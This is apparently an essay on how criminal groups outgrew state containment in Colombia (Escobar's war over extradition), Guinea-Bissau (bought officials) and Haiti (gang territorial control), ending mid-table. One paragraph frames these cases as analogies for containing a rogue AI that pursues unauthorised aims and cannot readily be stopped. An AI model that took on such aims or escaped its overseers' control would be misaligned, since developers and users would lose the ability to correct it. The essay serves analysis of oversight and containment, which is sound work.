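# When criminal power exceeds the state: Colombia, Guinea-Bissau, Haiti and the warning signs for rogue AI

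## Criminal power, containment and three ways a state can lose

Organised crime exists in almost every country, and very few governments have ever got rid of it. Most only contain it. Traffickers and extortion gangs still make money, but they avoid the police instead of fighting them, bribe customs officers rather than cabinet ministers, and have no say in which laws parliament passes. Containment failed in Colombia in the 1980s and early 1990s, in Guinea-Bissau from about 2005 and in Haiti in the 2020s. Colombian cocaine traffickers carried out bombings and assassinations until a new constitution banned the extradition of Colombian citizens in 1991. In Guinea-Bissau, a small West African state on the cocaine route to Europe, traffickers bought the protection of political and military leaders. In Haiti, a coalition of formerly rival gangs called Viv Ansanm ("Living Together") attacked the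 state in 2024 and overran most of the capital, Port-au-Prince.

Political scientists usually describe such failures with an idea from the German sociologist Max Weber, who in a 1919 lecture defined the state as the community that successfully claims a monopoly of legitimate physical force within a territory. A state has this monopoly of violence when it alone uses or authorises force there. A private guard with a licensed pistol does not break the monopoly, because the state has authorised the weapon, but a gang that runs a checkpoint and charges lorries to pass does.

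No state holds this monopoly completely, since people commit murder and armed robbery everywhere, so it is best seen as a matter of degree. Armed groups on the government's own side can also weaken it. In an article that Carroll (2026) reposted in *Bullets Flying in every Direction in Haiti*, Fritznel Octave of *The Haitian Times* counts six forces now fighting Haiti's gangs. One is a brigade that a former president set up to guard nature reserves. It claims more than 3,000 members, and the state has largely lost control of them. Vigilantes also fight the gangs, often alongside the police, and the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime (GI-TOC, 2025), a research organisation, warned that some of these groups could become criminal themselves.

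Containment means keeping criminal groups too weak to dictate policy, control public office or hold territory against the state, without eliminating them. Breakdown is the failure of containment in at least one of those three respects. Applying these definitions takes judgement, because one corrupt mayor, or one housing estate that the police avoid after dark, is a local breakdown but hardly a national one. Colombia, Guinea-Bissau and Haiti are clearer cases because containment failed at the level of national law, national leaders or the capital city. Violence can be high even where containment holds, since gangs can kill one another in large numbers without threatening the government.

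### Why a government may settle for containment

Suppose, for example, that the police break up an organisation that supplies a third of the cocaine in some market. Supply falls but customers still want cocaine, so the price rises, and rivals who already have growers, boats and friendly officials can fill the gap at a higher profit than before. The government has spent money and officers have died, but a competitor benefits. When Colombian police killed Pablo Escobar, leader of the Medellín traffickers, in 1993, the Cali traffickers gained. Several groups may also fight over the vacant share, which can lead to more bloodshed.

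Decisive victory is important in most models of civil war. In *Logics of violence in criminal war*, Benjamin Lessing, a political scientist who studies conflict between cartels and states, argues that such a victory is impossible or undesirable when a state fights a cartel.

The argument from replacement is weaker for extortion. A lorry driver does not want to pay at a roadblock, so when the police remove the gang, he does not look for another one. In Haiti, though, gangs have also had willing customers among politicians and business owners, who pay for their services. Arresting gang members leaves these patrons in place to hire the next gang, and GI-TOC's *Brokers and patrons* (2026) argues that arrests alone let the system rebuild itself.

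After gangs had taken most of Port-au-Prince, the International Crisis Group (2025), which researches armed conflicts, urged foreign partners to give a new UN-backed force the means to retake territory. It also recommended that, once the balance of force favoured the state again, Haitian authorities negotiate with the gangs to reduce violence and get them to demobilise.

The drawback of containment is that criminal organisations survive with their money, guns and contacts. Containment works only while they stay weaker than the state in the respects that matter, so a government that settles for it needs a way to notice when that changes.

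### Policy, office and territory

A criminal group can force a change of policy while leaving the government in place and its ministries, courts and army working. It attacks the people responsible for the policy until they decide that keeping it isn't worth the deaths. Colombia's traffickers wanted above all to avoid trial in the United States, and for six years after 1991 the constitution barred their extradition.

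Buying office, by contrast, may need very little violence. Traffickers pay the people who command the police, the port or the airfield. Cocaine remains illegal, but nobody with the power to enforce the law does so. In Guinea-Bissau, according to GI-TOC's *Cocaine politics in West Africa* (2022), cocaine profits have financed a "remarkably resilient" protection network made up of parts of the state itself, which makes it hard to separate the criminals from the state. Foreign traffickers supplied the cocaine and the money, while presidents, ministers and officers protected the trade. Criminal power exceeded the state's in the sense that no public body could act against the trade, because the people who would have had to give the order were being paid not to.

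Territory is the most visible of the three losses. An armed group keeps the police out of a district, taxes whatever moves through it, and in time settles disputes and sets rules there. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) describes this change in Haiti between 2022 and 2025, from largely opportunistic predation to structured territorial control. ABC News' *Forces snatch critical territory back from Haitian gangs as many celebrate* (2026) reports that when gangs set fire to the police station in Carrefour, on the south-western edge of the capital, in December 2026, the police said no officer had worked there for more than three years. The GI-TOC consultant Sophie Rutenbar said the leader of the local gang had "a very strong system of internal governance".

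A criminal group can succeed in one of these respects without succeeding in the others. Escobar's side won on extradition, but he was dead two and a half years later. The traffickers in Bissau ruled no district and needed soldiers to guard their deliveries. Viv Ansanm held most of Port-au-Prince in 2025 but still had to seek allies in government. The International Crisis Group described gangs intent on placing allies there before the transitional administration wound down in February 2026.

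The three kinds of loss can still reinforce one another. A gang that controls a road has something to offer a politician, who can offer weapons or immunity in return. *Report offers new insight into Haitian gangs as general election looms* (Coto, 2026) summarises a UN expert panel's findings on Haitian gangs with political and economic backers. So the labels "policy", "office" and "territory" name the most important loss in each country, but not the only one.

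Criminals did not formally replace the government in any of the three countries. No trafficker or gang leader proclaimed himself president, and foreign states went on dealing with the official authorities. Soldiers did overthrow the government of Guinea-Bissau in 2012, when senior officers were heavily involved in the cocaine trade, but they acted as the national army and put a civilian in the presidency. Lessing's contrast between rebels and cartels helps explain the pattern, since rebels fight a state to take what it has and cartels fight it to change how it behaves. An observer watching only for a formal criminal takeover would therefore have missed all three breakdowns.

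### Measuring criminal power

Of the three losses, a policy concession is the easiest to put a date on and the hardest to attribute. The text of a constitution is public, but a delegate who dislikes extradition on principle, one who has taken a bribe and one who fears for a child's life all cast the same vote. Some concessions leave no trace, such as a bill that a frightened minister never introduces.

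The purchase of office can be measured by the number and rank of officials whom investigators can tie to the drug trade. Sometimes the evidence is direct. Police who raided a traffickers' warehouse in Bissau in 2007 found a whiteboard that mapped leading figures of the state, with what looked like a rough record of payments. But prosecutions become rarer as traffickers gain control of the police and the courts, so a low count may mean either that the government is clean or that traffickers control it. When few cases reach trial, people have to rely more on rumour to judge which officials are involved.

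General crime indices do not solve this. ENACT's *Guinea-Bissau*, a profile from a project that scores organised crime across Africa, places the country only 34th of 54 for overall criminality. The score covers many illegal markets, from human smuggling to extortion, and a state can rank low on most of them while its leaders protect one very lucrative market.

Comparisons of criminal revenue with the state's budget are common and often misleading. GI-TOC estimates that two to three tonnes of cocaine cross Guinea-Bissau every month. The German broadcaster DW values this flow at up to €210 million a month, which it says is more than the country's annual budget. That figure requires a price of about €70,000 a kilogram, which DW gives for cities such as Berlin, Paris and London. Most of the money clearly never reaches Bissau, since the same method gives about €2.5 billion a year and ENACT puts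 the country's entire GDP at $2.2 billion.

The protectors earn only a fee. In 2013 intermediaries for the head of the armed forces told undercover informants of the US Drug Enforcement Administration that the network would take 13 percent of a shipment. One negotiation cannot establish that this rate was typical, but if it was, the local share would be about an eighth of the headline value, which is still a great deal of money in such a poor country.

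An older UNODC comparison has a different fault because it sets a whole region's drug spending against one small country's income. It compared the $800 million that it estimated people spent on illicit drugs in West Africa in 2009 with Guinea-Bissau's national income of $400 million. GI-TOC estimates that gangs in Haiti extort between $60 million and $75 million a year from container transport. That is closer to the right quantity because it covers what the gangs themselves collect, but it is still an estimate, since gangs publish no accounts.

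The most quoted figure on territory is that gangs control 90 percent of Port-au-Prince. Michigan Public's *Haiti's gangs have 'near-total control' of the capital, U.N. says* (2025) reports that the head of UNODC gave this figure to the UN Security Council in July 2025. Earlier UN figures, collected by ACAPS (2023), a group that analyses humanitarian crises, were 60 percent for December 2022 and about 80 percent for April 2023. In November 2024 a UN official put the share at around 85 percent "by some estimates", according to UN News (2024). Some of this rise is surely real, given what happened in the city in those years. The individual figures deserve less trust than the upward trend, for several reasons.

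"Control" has no fixed meaning. It may mean that the police cannot enter, that residents pay a tax, or only that armed men are often around. BINUH's *Haiti* (2026), from the UN's office in the country, maps one contested area north of the capital's centre and labels the map "gang presence", which is a weaker claim than control. Estimates can therefore differ widely. Early in 2023, the Jamaica Gleaner (2023) reported that the UN put gang control of Port-au-Prince at 60 percent, while most people on the city's streets said the true number was closer to 100. Even when gangs were reported to control 90 percent of the capital, the state had not gone. The UN official who briefed the Security Council in July 2025 still spoke of a "total collapse of state presence" there as something that might happen, according to Citizen Digital's *Gangs now control 90% of Haitian capital*.

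Estimates of gang control also cover different areas. In an April 2026 interview, Haiti's police chief said gangs controlled 72 percent of the metropolitan area, down from 85 percent (Odigène, 2026, *PNH Chief Says Gangs Control 72% of Metropolitan Area*). The UN's earlier figure of 90 percent was for "the capital", so the difference does not necessarily mean that gangs had lost 18 points. The police chief also had an interest in showing progress. Two weeks before the interview, the UN human rights office had found that armed groups were still consolidating their hold despite more aggressive policing (Pelaez-Fernandez and Morland, 2026, *Gangs tighten grip on Haiti despite more aggressive policing, UN report finds*).

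The same UN office also estimated that one in four Haitians lived under gang control. For most purposes, the share of people is a better measure than the share of a city's area, which counts an empty hillside the same as a crowded slum. Any of these numbers can go out of date quickly. ABC News' *Haitians dare to dream of new life as forces sharpen attacks* (2026) reported that by early December 2026, Haitian and foreign forces were pushing gangs out of districts the gangs had held for years.

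Comparing the number of police with the number of gang members is also hard, because counts of police vary widely. Octave's article cites a Crisis Group assessment that Haiti has about 10,000 active officers, compared with 13,196 at the end of 2023. But in 2024 DW quoted the police chief at the time as saying the country had only 5,000. The difference may depend on whether the count includes everyone on the payroll or only those fit and present for duty. The smaller number is the relevant one for a state under attack.

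Nobody keeps a list of gang members. The UN has said that up to half of them are children, and it is unclear how many of those carry guns. Even the number of gangs is uncertain. GI-TOC's *Gangs of Haiti* put it at around 95 in the capital in 2022, while Dickinson (2026), in *Haitian gangs expand reach as police are accused of ‘summary executions’*, gives at least 26 for the capital and its surroundings. Mergers may explain part of the difference, as may different views of how large an armed group must be to count as a gang. The ratio of police to gang members would be a rough guide even with perfect data, because the police must cover a country of about 12 million people, while a gang can mass its members on a single road.

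A rogue AI pursues aims that its developers and users did not authorise, and they cannot readily stop it. People who study that danger look at cases like these because developers and governments might one day also have to keep a capable opponent weak when they cannot eliminate it. Colombia, Guinea-Bissau and Haiti show how such an opponent outgrew the people who were supposed to contain it, and what they could have noticed beforehand.

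## Colombia, 1981–1997: the traffickers' war against extradition

Colombia's cocaine traffickers could bribe a judge at home, threaten his family or have him killed, but they could do little to a judge in Florida. American courts also gave life sentences, while the longest sentence in Colombia was 30 years. The traffickers therefore spent most of a decade fighting over whether Colombia could legally send its own citizens abroad for trial.

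In September 1979, Colombia and the United States signed a treaty that, unlike their earlier ones, required Colombia to extradite its own citizens in some cases. According to Sherman (1991), a legal commentator critical of US drug policy, the Colombian government could in most cases choose whether to hand over a citizen, but it had to do so if the accused had acted in both countries and meant to complete the crime in the United States. This rule covered traffickers who shipped cocaine from Medellín to Miami.

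A leaked White House memorandum had accused President Julio César Turbay of links to drug traffickers, and Sherman argues that Turbay signed the treaty to clear his name and secure American aid. Many Colombian politicians saw the treaty as an affront to national sovereignty, but Congress approved it in October 1980. Turbay was abroad when the bill was ready for signature, so a minister signed it in his place, which became important six years later.

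### Death to Kidnappers

The traffickers first joined forces against guerrillas. In the late 1970s, the left-wing guerrilla group M-19 started kidnapping traffickers and their relatives for ransom. Lessing (2012), in *The Logic of Violence in Criminal War*, describes a national meeting that traffickers held in November 1981, after M-19 had kidnapped a relative of Jorge Luis Ochoa, one of Escobar's main allies. By some accounts, 200 people attended. Escobar and another trafficker, Carlos Lehder, argued that the kidnappings would stop only if the traffickers hit back. The others agreed and contributed money, men and weapons to a joint force called Muerte a Secuestradores ("Death to Kidnappers"), or MAS.

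MAS announced itself by dropping thousands of leaflets on a packed football stadium in Cali. Later its men left members of M-19 bound and gagged outside a newspaper office in Medellín. Army and police units that were hunting the guerrillas secretly cooperated with MAS, which captured, tortured and murdered dozens, possibly hundreds, of M-19 members and associates. Eventually the leaders of both sides met in Panama. M-19 freed its captives and stopped kidnapping traffickers.

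The alliance continued after the quarrel with M-19 ended. Smugglers who had worked separately now shared a fund, and for several years they divided the US market peacefully. Escobar gained the most, because he was good at organising violence and the others kept paying him for protection. Lessing thinks Escobar also concluded that the traffickers could perhaps stand up to the state, since M-19 had done so and MAS had stood up to M-19. This is a guess about Escobar's thinking, though it fits what he did next.

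Escobar already used force on individual officials, offering them *plata o plomo* (silver or lead), meaning a bribe or a bullet. In 1976 officers of the DAS, an intelligence agency with police powers, arrested him over a fairly small load of cocaine. He bribed judges, and when the case still looked likely to come to court, he had the arresting officers murdered. At that stage he wanted only to escape one prosecution.

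### A seat in Congress and a murdered minister

In 1982 Escobar tried to gain influence legally. He had paid for football grounds and a housing estate in the poor districts of Medellín. Jairo Ortega, a candidate for the lower house, put him on his list as an alternate. Both had attached themselves to New Liberalism, a reformist breakaway from the Liberal Party led by Luis Carlos Galán and Rodrigo Lara Bonilla. Its leaders wanted to keep drug money out of politics and expelled the two men mid-campaign. Ortega and Escobar found another patron among the Liberals and won the seat anyway. Colombia's top news magazine, *Semana*, ran a flattering profile of Escobar as a home-grown Robin Hood.

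Escobar's political career collapsed within about a year. President Belisario Betancur, a Conservative, had made Lara Bonilla justice minister, and Lara Bonilla began to investigate drug money in politics. Ortega responded in the House by presenting evidence that the minister had taken a trafficker's contribution, which Escobar had arranged to produce. Lara Bonilla then publicly denounced Escobar as a trafficker. The newspaper *El Espectador* reprinted a report of Escobar's 1976 arrest, and in October 1983 Lara Bonilla had him expelled from Congress. In March 1984 the police raided Tranquilandia, a cocaine-processing town in the jungle, and seized 14 tonnes of cocaine, then the largest haul in the world.

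Extradition was not yet a real threat, because Betancur would not use the treaty that had been in force since March 1982. In 1983, he refused to hand over 23 alleged traffickers and insisted on trying them in Colombia (Edmonds-Poli and Shirk, *Extradition and International Cooperation*, 2025).

On 30 April 1984 two gunmen on a motorcycle killed Lara Bonilla. Betancur declared a state of siege, which allowed him to rule partly by decree, and announced at the funeral that he would extradite traffickers after all. Soon afterwards he signed an extradition order for Lehder. Escobar, Lehder and the Ochoas fled to Panama. Sherman instead attributes the change of policy to Colombia's economic trouble and Betancur's need for American help. That may be why he stuck to the policy, but its announcement at the minister's funeral is hard to explain without the murder.

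The traffickers' own actions had brought about the extraditions they feared. They began issuing threats as Los Extraditables ("the Extraditables"), under the slogan "Better a tomb in Colombia than a jail in the United States." In November 1984 a car bomb outside the US embassy killed a Colombian woman. UCDP's *Medellín Cartel*, a profile from a Swedish project that records deaths in armed conflict, reports that the cartel also threatened to kill ten judges for every suspect Colombia extradited. The threat was out of proportion to the number of extraditions. By December 1986 only 20 Colombians had been extradited to the United States on drug charges, none of them a cocaine lord, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Supreme Court of Colombia Halts Extradition of Drug Suspects to U.S* (1986).

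### The Palace of Justice and the Supreme Court

The Supreme Court ruled on extradition requests and on challenges to the treaty, so its justices were obvious targets. According to Latin America Reports' *Colombia marks 40 years since Palace of Justice guerrilla siege*, the police warned the heads of Colombia's high courts on 17 October 1985 that M-19 guerrillas might try to seize the Palace of Justice, the Supreme Court's building in Bogotá. The guerrillas attacked on 6 November. The building's military and police guard had been withdrawn that day, and an official inquiry could not establish who had requested it.

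The government refused to negotiate and sent in the army. The fighting lasted 27 hours and killed about 100 people, according to CEJIL's *Rodríguez Vera y otros (Palacio de Justicia)*, a case summary from a human rights law organisation. Edmonds-Poli and Shirk put the death toll at 120. The dead included 11 of the court's 24 justices. Colombian courts and a truth commission later judged the army's operation excessive. Business Insider (2015) reports that the records of about 6,000 criminal cases burned, including Escobar's, and that a judge ruled in 1989 that the fire was deliberate.

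People still dispute whether the traffickers paid for the attack. The traffickers had been threatening the same justices, and M-19 also opposed the extradition treaty. A former hitman for Escobar said Escobar gave the guerrillas $2 million, according to Colombia Reports' *Six soldiers killed in southern Colombia guerrilla attack*. In 2006, a truth commission gave the same figure in its preliminary report, according to the U.S. Embassy Bogotá cable *Truth Commission Says Pablo Escobar Paid Leftist Guerrillas to Attack Supreme Court* (2006).

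The first official inquiry, by a special tribunal, had instead held M-19 solely responsible in June 1986, according to the Corte Suprema de Justicia's *Avances en justicia por hechos sucedidos en la toma y retoma* (2025), the court's own timeline of the case. Another cable, U.S. Embassy Bogotá's *Judges' Report on the Palace of Justice Attack* (1986), summarises the tribunal's reasoning that the threats, the burnt extradition files and M-19's dislike of the treaty might all be coincidence and did not prove that traffickers had taken part. The diplomats added that nobody could treat this finding as final. Colombia Reports' *Pablo Escobar’s involvement in 1985 palace of justice siege another urban myth?* (2020) reports that four former M-19 commanders denied in 2020 that traffickers had been behind the attack, and that one of them said he knew directly that M-19 had not even consulted the traffickers.

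These witnesses all have reasons to distort their accounts. A hitman may exaggerate his boss's reach, and former guerrillas do not want to be remembered as a drug lord's hired hands. Sherman makes a better argument against the theory, noting that two government ministries held copies of the extradition files, so burning the court's set would have achieved little. But the traffickers might have paid simply to terrify the court, so a payment remains possible, though nobody has proved it.

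The attack helped the traffickers, whoever paid for it. Gunmen killed another justice in July 1986, and several more resigned. The remaining justices filled the vacancies themselves, as the constitution required. By the end of that year, most of the justices were new, and all of them knew what had happened to their predecessors.

On 12 December 1986 the court unanimously struck down the law that had ratified the treaty, because Turbay had not signed it himself. The justices held that a minister standing in for the president could do his administrative work but not conduct foreign relations. Sherman notes that the constitution drew no such distinction, and that the court had previously ruled it could not review treaties at all. Five days after the ruling, gunmen killed Guillermo Cano, the editor of *El Espectador*. Lessing attributes the murder to Escobar, whom the paper had exposed.

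President Virgilio Barco, who had taken office in August, tried to fix the defect by signing the old bill himself. Colombia sent Lehder to the United States early in 1987, but by then opponents were challenging Barco's signature as well. They argued that he could not revive a law the court had annulled and that Congress would have to pass it again. The justices split twelve to twelve. On 25 June 1987 a temporary justice broke the tie in the opponents' favor, and the treaty became unenforceable.

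That December the government refused an American request to extradite Jorge Luis Ochoa on the grounds that no treaty was in force, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1987). Ochoa was in a Bogotá prison at the time, serving 20 months for a customs offence involving fighting bulls.

The legal scholar Luz Nagle, whom Edmonds-Poli and Shirk cite, argues that the justices followed their fear rather than the law. They had good reason to be afraid, but fear is unlikely to have decided everything, since twelve of them voted in 1987 to keep the treaty alive and the argument about the signature was a serious one. The court was so evenly divided, however, that intimidation could have decided the outcome by changing a single vote.

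### Galán's murder and "total war"

For the next two years Colombia extradited no one under the treaty. Galán, who had thrown Escobar out of New Liberalism in 1982, had meanwhile rejoined the Liberal Party. By the summer of 1989 he was the clear favourite to win the 1990 presidential election, and he vocally supported extradition. On 18 August 1989 gunmen shot him dead at a campaign rally outside Bogotá.

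Barco's Decree 1860 has the same date. It relied on the state of siege that Betancur had declared after Lara Bonilla's murder, and it let the Justice Ministry send suspects to the United States without asking the Supreme Court first. Sherman explains that Barco chose a decree because he had little chance of getting the treaty through Congress again. Security forces also began to confiscate traffickers' property.

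Sherman, writing soon after the events, suspected that the murder had served as a pretext for the decree. He reports that Colombian ministers had drafted it months earlier in consultation with the US Justice Department, and he doubted that shrewd traffickers would kill a popular politician when the law was already in their favour. Even if the decree was drafted in advance, the traffickers could still have ordered the murder, since a government can keep an unpopular measure ready until the public will accept it. They also had a motive, because the law would not have stayed in their favour for long if Galán had become president. Lessing has little doubt that they ordered the killing. Edmonds-Poli and Shirk cite a 2016 report that Colombia's former intelligence chief had gone to prison over the murder, so the traffickers may also have had help inside the state.

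The decree's legal basis was uncertain. In October 1989 the Supreme Court upheld it but struck down the confiscations, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Top Colombian Court Upholds Law Extraditing Drug Barons*. The Los Angeles Times' *Extradition Rules Altered by Court* then quoted a justice as saying that the president could not extradite by direct order, but that extraditions could proceed under a 101-year-old treaty. Barco continued the extraditions, and the Los Angeles Times' *Colombia Drug Lord Surrenders* reports that 49 traffickers were extradited under his decrees. Edmonds-Poli and Shirk cite a count of only two dozen Colombian nationals between 1987 and 1991, and part of the difference may be foreigners whom Colombia also extradited.

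On 23 August 1989 the Extraditables declared "a widespread and total war" on the government, judges who handled extradition and journalists who criticised the group. In early September a bomb wrecked the headquarters of *El Espectador*. On 27 November another destroyed Avianca flight 203 soon after it left Bogotá for Cali. César Gaviria, who had replaced Galán as the Liberal candidate, was due to fly on it but did not board. The Los Angeles Times counted 107 dead on the aircraft, while Lessing gives a total of 110, including people on the ground. On 6 December a bomb at the DAS headquarters in Bogotá killed dozens of people.

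In Medellín, Escobar offered several thousand dollars to anyone who killed a policeman. Hundreds of officers died, most of them ordinary street police with no say over extradition. His campaign also killed an attorney general, a state governor and many judges. Some accounts blame him for more than he did. They attribute the murders of two left-wing presidential candidates in early 1990 to him, for example, but Lessing thinks right-wing paramilitary leaders were most likely responsible.

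The state did real damage in return. Barco set up elite police units, and before the end of 1989 they had killed José Gonzalo Rodríguez Gacha, another of the cartel's leaders, but they could not find Escobar. The Los Angeles Times put the cost of the drug war at about $2 billion a year.

### Surrender by decree

Gaviria won the 1990 election, and in July, just before he took office, the Extraditables announced a truce. In his acceptance speech Gaviria said that reducing drug violence should come before ending the drug trade, which he regarded as a much larger and harder problem. Putting violence first allowed him to offer traffickers concessions, and in September he decreed that those who surrendered and confessed would not be extradited. They could also cut their sentences by up to half by giving up their illegal wealth and informing on their associates.

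Escobar had begun taking hostages at about the same time. His men seized a group of journalists that included Diana Turbay, the daughter of the former president, and later an editor of *El Tiempo*, the country's leading daily. The Los Angeles Times counted 11 kidnapped journalists, two of whom died. Lessing doubts that Escobar planned the first kidnapping as a reply to the decree, since the timing does not fit. But Escobar soon saw that the hostages gave him leverage, because they belonged to Bogotá's small elite. Their friends and relatives formed a committee, which included two former presidents, and urged Gaviria to give Escobar the same amnesty Barco had given M-19.

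Gaviria refused the amnesty, and the government kept insisting that it had nothing to negotiate. But Lessing writes that the two sides bargained for almost nine months over the details of the surrender, including the physical conditions of Escobar's imprisonment. The government added guarantees of due process, then issued a new decree requiring a trafficker to confess to only one crime, rather than all of them, to avoid extradition. The three Ochoa brothers gave themselves up. On 20 May 1991 Escobar released his last two captives.

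He still did not surrender, because the decree's protection rested on emergency powers and would expire on 5 July with the old constitution. An elected assembly of 73 members was writing the new one. On 19 June it voted by secret ballot, 51 to 13 with five abstentions and four members absent, to add the sentence "the extradition of native-born Colombians is prohibited." Colombians who had committed crimes abroad would face trial at home.

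Within hours a government helicopter picked up Escobar in the hills and flew him to a jail above Envigado, his home town near Medellín. An 82-year-old priest who had helped to arrange the surrender travelled with him, and later said that an official had told him to "prepare for good news" once it was clear that the assembly would vote that day. The jail was a former drug rehabilitation centre. Escobar's quarters measured about 1,000 square feet, ten times the size of a normal Colombian cell. At his insistence, the local authorities in Envigado, where he was popular, chose 40 guards, and the army and police stayed outside the fence.

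Two weeks later the cartel announced that it was dismantling its "entire military organization" because the assembly had ended extradition, and it promised to stop attacking people who had supported extradition (Los Angeles Times, *Drug Cartel Renounces Terrorism*).

### Did violence win the ban?

Officials denied that Escobar had received special terms. "His treatment will not be any different from what the law requires," Gaviria said on the day of the surrender. This was true in a narrow sense, because the government had spent nine months changing the law to suit people in Escobar's position. *Semana* supported the policy but called it an implicit admission that the state could not capture the big traffickers.

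Gaviria's government issued the surrender decrees itself, and it softened them while Escobar was holding hostages. Those changes were very probably concessions to violence, even if Gaviria had wanted some form of plea bargain from the start.

The constitutional ban is a harder case, because an elected assembly passed it and Colombians had many reasons to want it. Politicians had objected to extraditing citizens since 1980, before the traffickers attacked anyone over it. Betancur refused to extradite until 1984 and was popular for standing up to Washington. Polls in 1991 showed wide opposition to extradition. Some people objected on grounds of sovereignty, and others thought it wrong that Colombians in American prisons were serving life sentences, which no Colombian court could have imposed. Edmonds-Poli and Shirk also mention tacit support for the money the drug trade brought in. The United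 States gave the assembly little reason to hesitate, since it had pledged $41 million in anti-drug aid four months earlier even though it already expected the ban.

The size of the majority also makes it less likely that bribery decided the vote. Nineteen of the 51 delegates who voted for the ban would have had to switch sides to produce a tie. Bribery on that scale is possible but would have been hard to hide. A month before the vote, the US ambassador, Thomas McNamara, said that traffickers' bribes and intimidation had prevented a "free and democratic debate". But he did not say how many delegates had taken money, and he was not a neutral source, since he represented the country that was about to lose its extraditions.

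Yet the violence influenced public opinion in 1991. Another common reason Colombians gave for opposing extradition was that it had caused a surge in narco-terrorism. People who thought this wanted the ban partly to stop the bombings, as the traffickers intended. When Congress took up the question again in 1997, most Colombians favoured extradition, so many of those who had opposed it earlier cannot have done so on fixed principle.

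The violence had also left fewer people to argue for extradition. Lara Bonilla, Cano and Galán were dead well before the assembly met, and any delegate who considered taking up their cause knew how they had died. Although the ballot was secret, delegates who wanted to speak for extradition had to do so openly.

The former defence minister Rafael Pardo has a different objection, which is that the order of events is wrong. If the traffickers were fighting against extradition, the violence should have followed it. Instead, he points out, Colombia twice turned to extradition after a murder, and there was a great deal of violence between 1986 and 1989, when extradition was mostly impossible. The dates bear him out to a large extent:

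| Period | Could Colombia extradite its citizens? | What had changed |
|---|---|---|
| March 1982 to April 1984 | Yes, but Betancur refused | The treaty came into force |
| May 1984 to December 1986 | Yes | Traffickers murdered Lara Bonilla |
| December 1986 to August 1989 | No, apart from a few disputed months in 1987 | The Supreme Court ruled against the ratifying law |
| August 1989 to July 1991 | Yes, by decree, but from September 1990 not those who surrendered and confessed | Gunmen murdered Galán |
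| July 1991 to late 1997 | No | The new constitution banned it |

Lessing replies that it is odd to count Galán's murder as violence from a time when extradition was unavailable, since by most accounts Escobar killed him to keep it that way. He also argues that besides violent lobbying, meaning attacks on leaders to change the law, Escobar was intimidating the police and judges who might arrest or convict him, which he needed to do whatever the law said about extradition.

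Pardo's point is a reason to doubt that the traffickers' success was simple. For most of the 1980s the campaign made their position worse, because each famous murder pushed a reluctant president into extraditing people. Violence began to help them only in 1990, when Gaviria offered a way out and Escobar had hostages to bargain with. The assembly of 1991 did not choose freely when it banned the extradition of Colombians. A peaceful Colombia might well have done the same, as many countries do, but probably not when Escobar needed it. The traffickers had prevailed on the issue that mattered most to them, two years after the government declared war on them.

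### Escape, death and repeal

The settlement lasted about a year. Escobar kept running his business from the jail, and the government knew it. When he had a disloyal associate brought there and murdered, officials finally tried to move him to a more secure prison, and he escaped in July 1992.

In 1993 Escobar said he would renew the "total war" because police persecution had left him no alternative, and car bombs went off in the cities again. This time he won nothing, because extradition was already ruled out and the government had no similar concession left to make. Its last bargain with him had also ended in embarrassment. He no longer had the united front that MAS had given him. The Cali traffickers, who preferred bribery to bombs, were now helping the state to hunt him, as were some of his former partners and American agencies. The police killed him in Medellín on 2 December 1993.

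The ban on extradition stayed in force for four years after Escobar's death. Edmonds-Poli and Shirk argue that it emboldened other traffickers, guerrillas and paramilitaries, and note that violence reached some of its highest levels between 1992 and 1997. After President Ernesto Samper took office in 1994, it emerged that he had accepted campaign money from the Cali cartel. The United States responded in 1996 and 1997 by declaring that Colombia was not cooperating against drugs, which cut off most US economic aid. Colombian exporters feared that trade sanctions would follow.

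In April 1997 Samper asked Congress to lift the ban on extradition. Traffickers issued new threats, but this time legislators voted overwhelmingly for repeal. Edmonds-Poli and Shirk attribute the vote partly to American pressure and partly to a public that was angry and worn out after years under siege. The same exhaustion had helped the traffickers win the ban in 1991.

The repeal did not apply to past crimes, so the leaders of the Cali cartel were safe from extradition unless American prosecutors could charge them with new ones. The Colombian government also kept the right to refuse any request. Extraditions were slow for several years but increased after 2000. Between 1997 and March 2023, Colombia sent 2,789 people to the United States, more than any other country did. About 94 percent of them were Colombian citizens.

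## Why traffickers attack a state they do not want to govern

Escobar bombed an airliner and the headquarters of an intelligence agency, but he never tried to overthrow the Colombian government or make Medellín independent. According to *Logics of Violence in Cartel–State Conflict* (2017), traffickers in most parts of the world stay anonymous, run away or surrender when police enforce drug laws, rather than fight back. An explanation of Escobar's war therefore also has to explain why most traffickers don't attack the state.

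### The "criminal insurgency" view

In the 2000s several military and security scholars began calling violent drug gangs "criminal insurgencies" or "criminal guerrillas". The comparison had some basis, since the gangs attacked soldiers and police and often used guerrilla tactics. It also implied a remedy, and governments often modelled their campaigns against cartels on earlier ones against guerrillas.

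Lessing (2012), in *Violent Corruption and Violent Lobbying*, objects that insurgents, unlike cartels, want to take over the central government or rule a region, and have a reasonable chance of doing so. He cites a count by the political scientists James Fearon and David Laitin in which rebels won outright in 24 percent of civil wars over the central government and 17 percent of wars over autonomy. In another 23 percent of the autonomy wars, rebels fought the state to a draw and gained self-rule.

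Fearon and Laitin also remarked that rebels rarely promise to disband once the government changes a particular policy. The Extraditables promised almost exactly that in December 1986, when they said they would stop their attacks as soon as Colombia outlawed extradition. *Logics of violence in criminal war* argues that scholars could call such groups insurgents only by redefining insurgency as anything that weakens a state. Lessing instead uses the term "war of constraint" for a fight to change an opponent's behaviour without replacing the opponent.

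Rebels often keep fighting for power because they expect the government to break its promises once they disarm. Traffickers have even more reason to distrust a government, which can hardly sign a public treaty with them. But *The Logic of Violence in Drug Wars* (Lessing, 2014) argues that seizing the state would not help them make a concession permanent, because other countries would never accept a government that openly gave itself a legal monopoly on drug trafficking.

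The definition of war also affects which conflicts researchers study. The Armed Conflict Dataset, which Lessing calls probably the most widely used source of its kind, covers only conflicts over government or territory. In 2012 it had no entries for Brazil or for Mexico's drug war, in which about 47,000 people had died since 2006.

*Criminal Politics* (2017) makes the related criticism that political scientists neglected organised crime because they did not regard it as political. Lessing would probably agree in part, since he compares cartels to interest groups that spend money to influence policy. But he distinguishes groups that want to govern from those that want the government to leave them alone. This distinction is clearer for Colombia's traffickers than for Rio de Janeiro's gangs, which have kept order and provided welfare in the slums they control.

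### Fighting or hiding, law or enforcement

A government's leaders make the law, but police, prosecutors and judges decide how far anyone applies it. Lessing calls attempts to influence the law lobbying and attempts to influence enforcement corruption. Traffickers can pursue either one quietly or with violence, which gives four strategies. Colombia's two main cartels supply an example of each:

| | Aimed at the law | Aimed at enforcement |
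|---|---|---|
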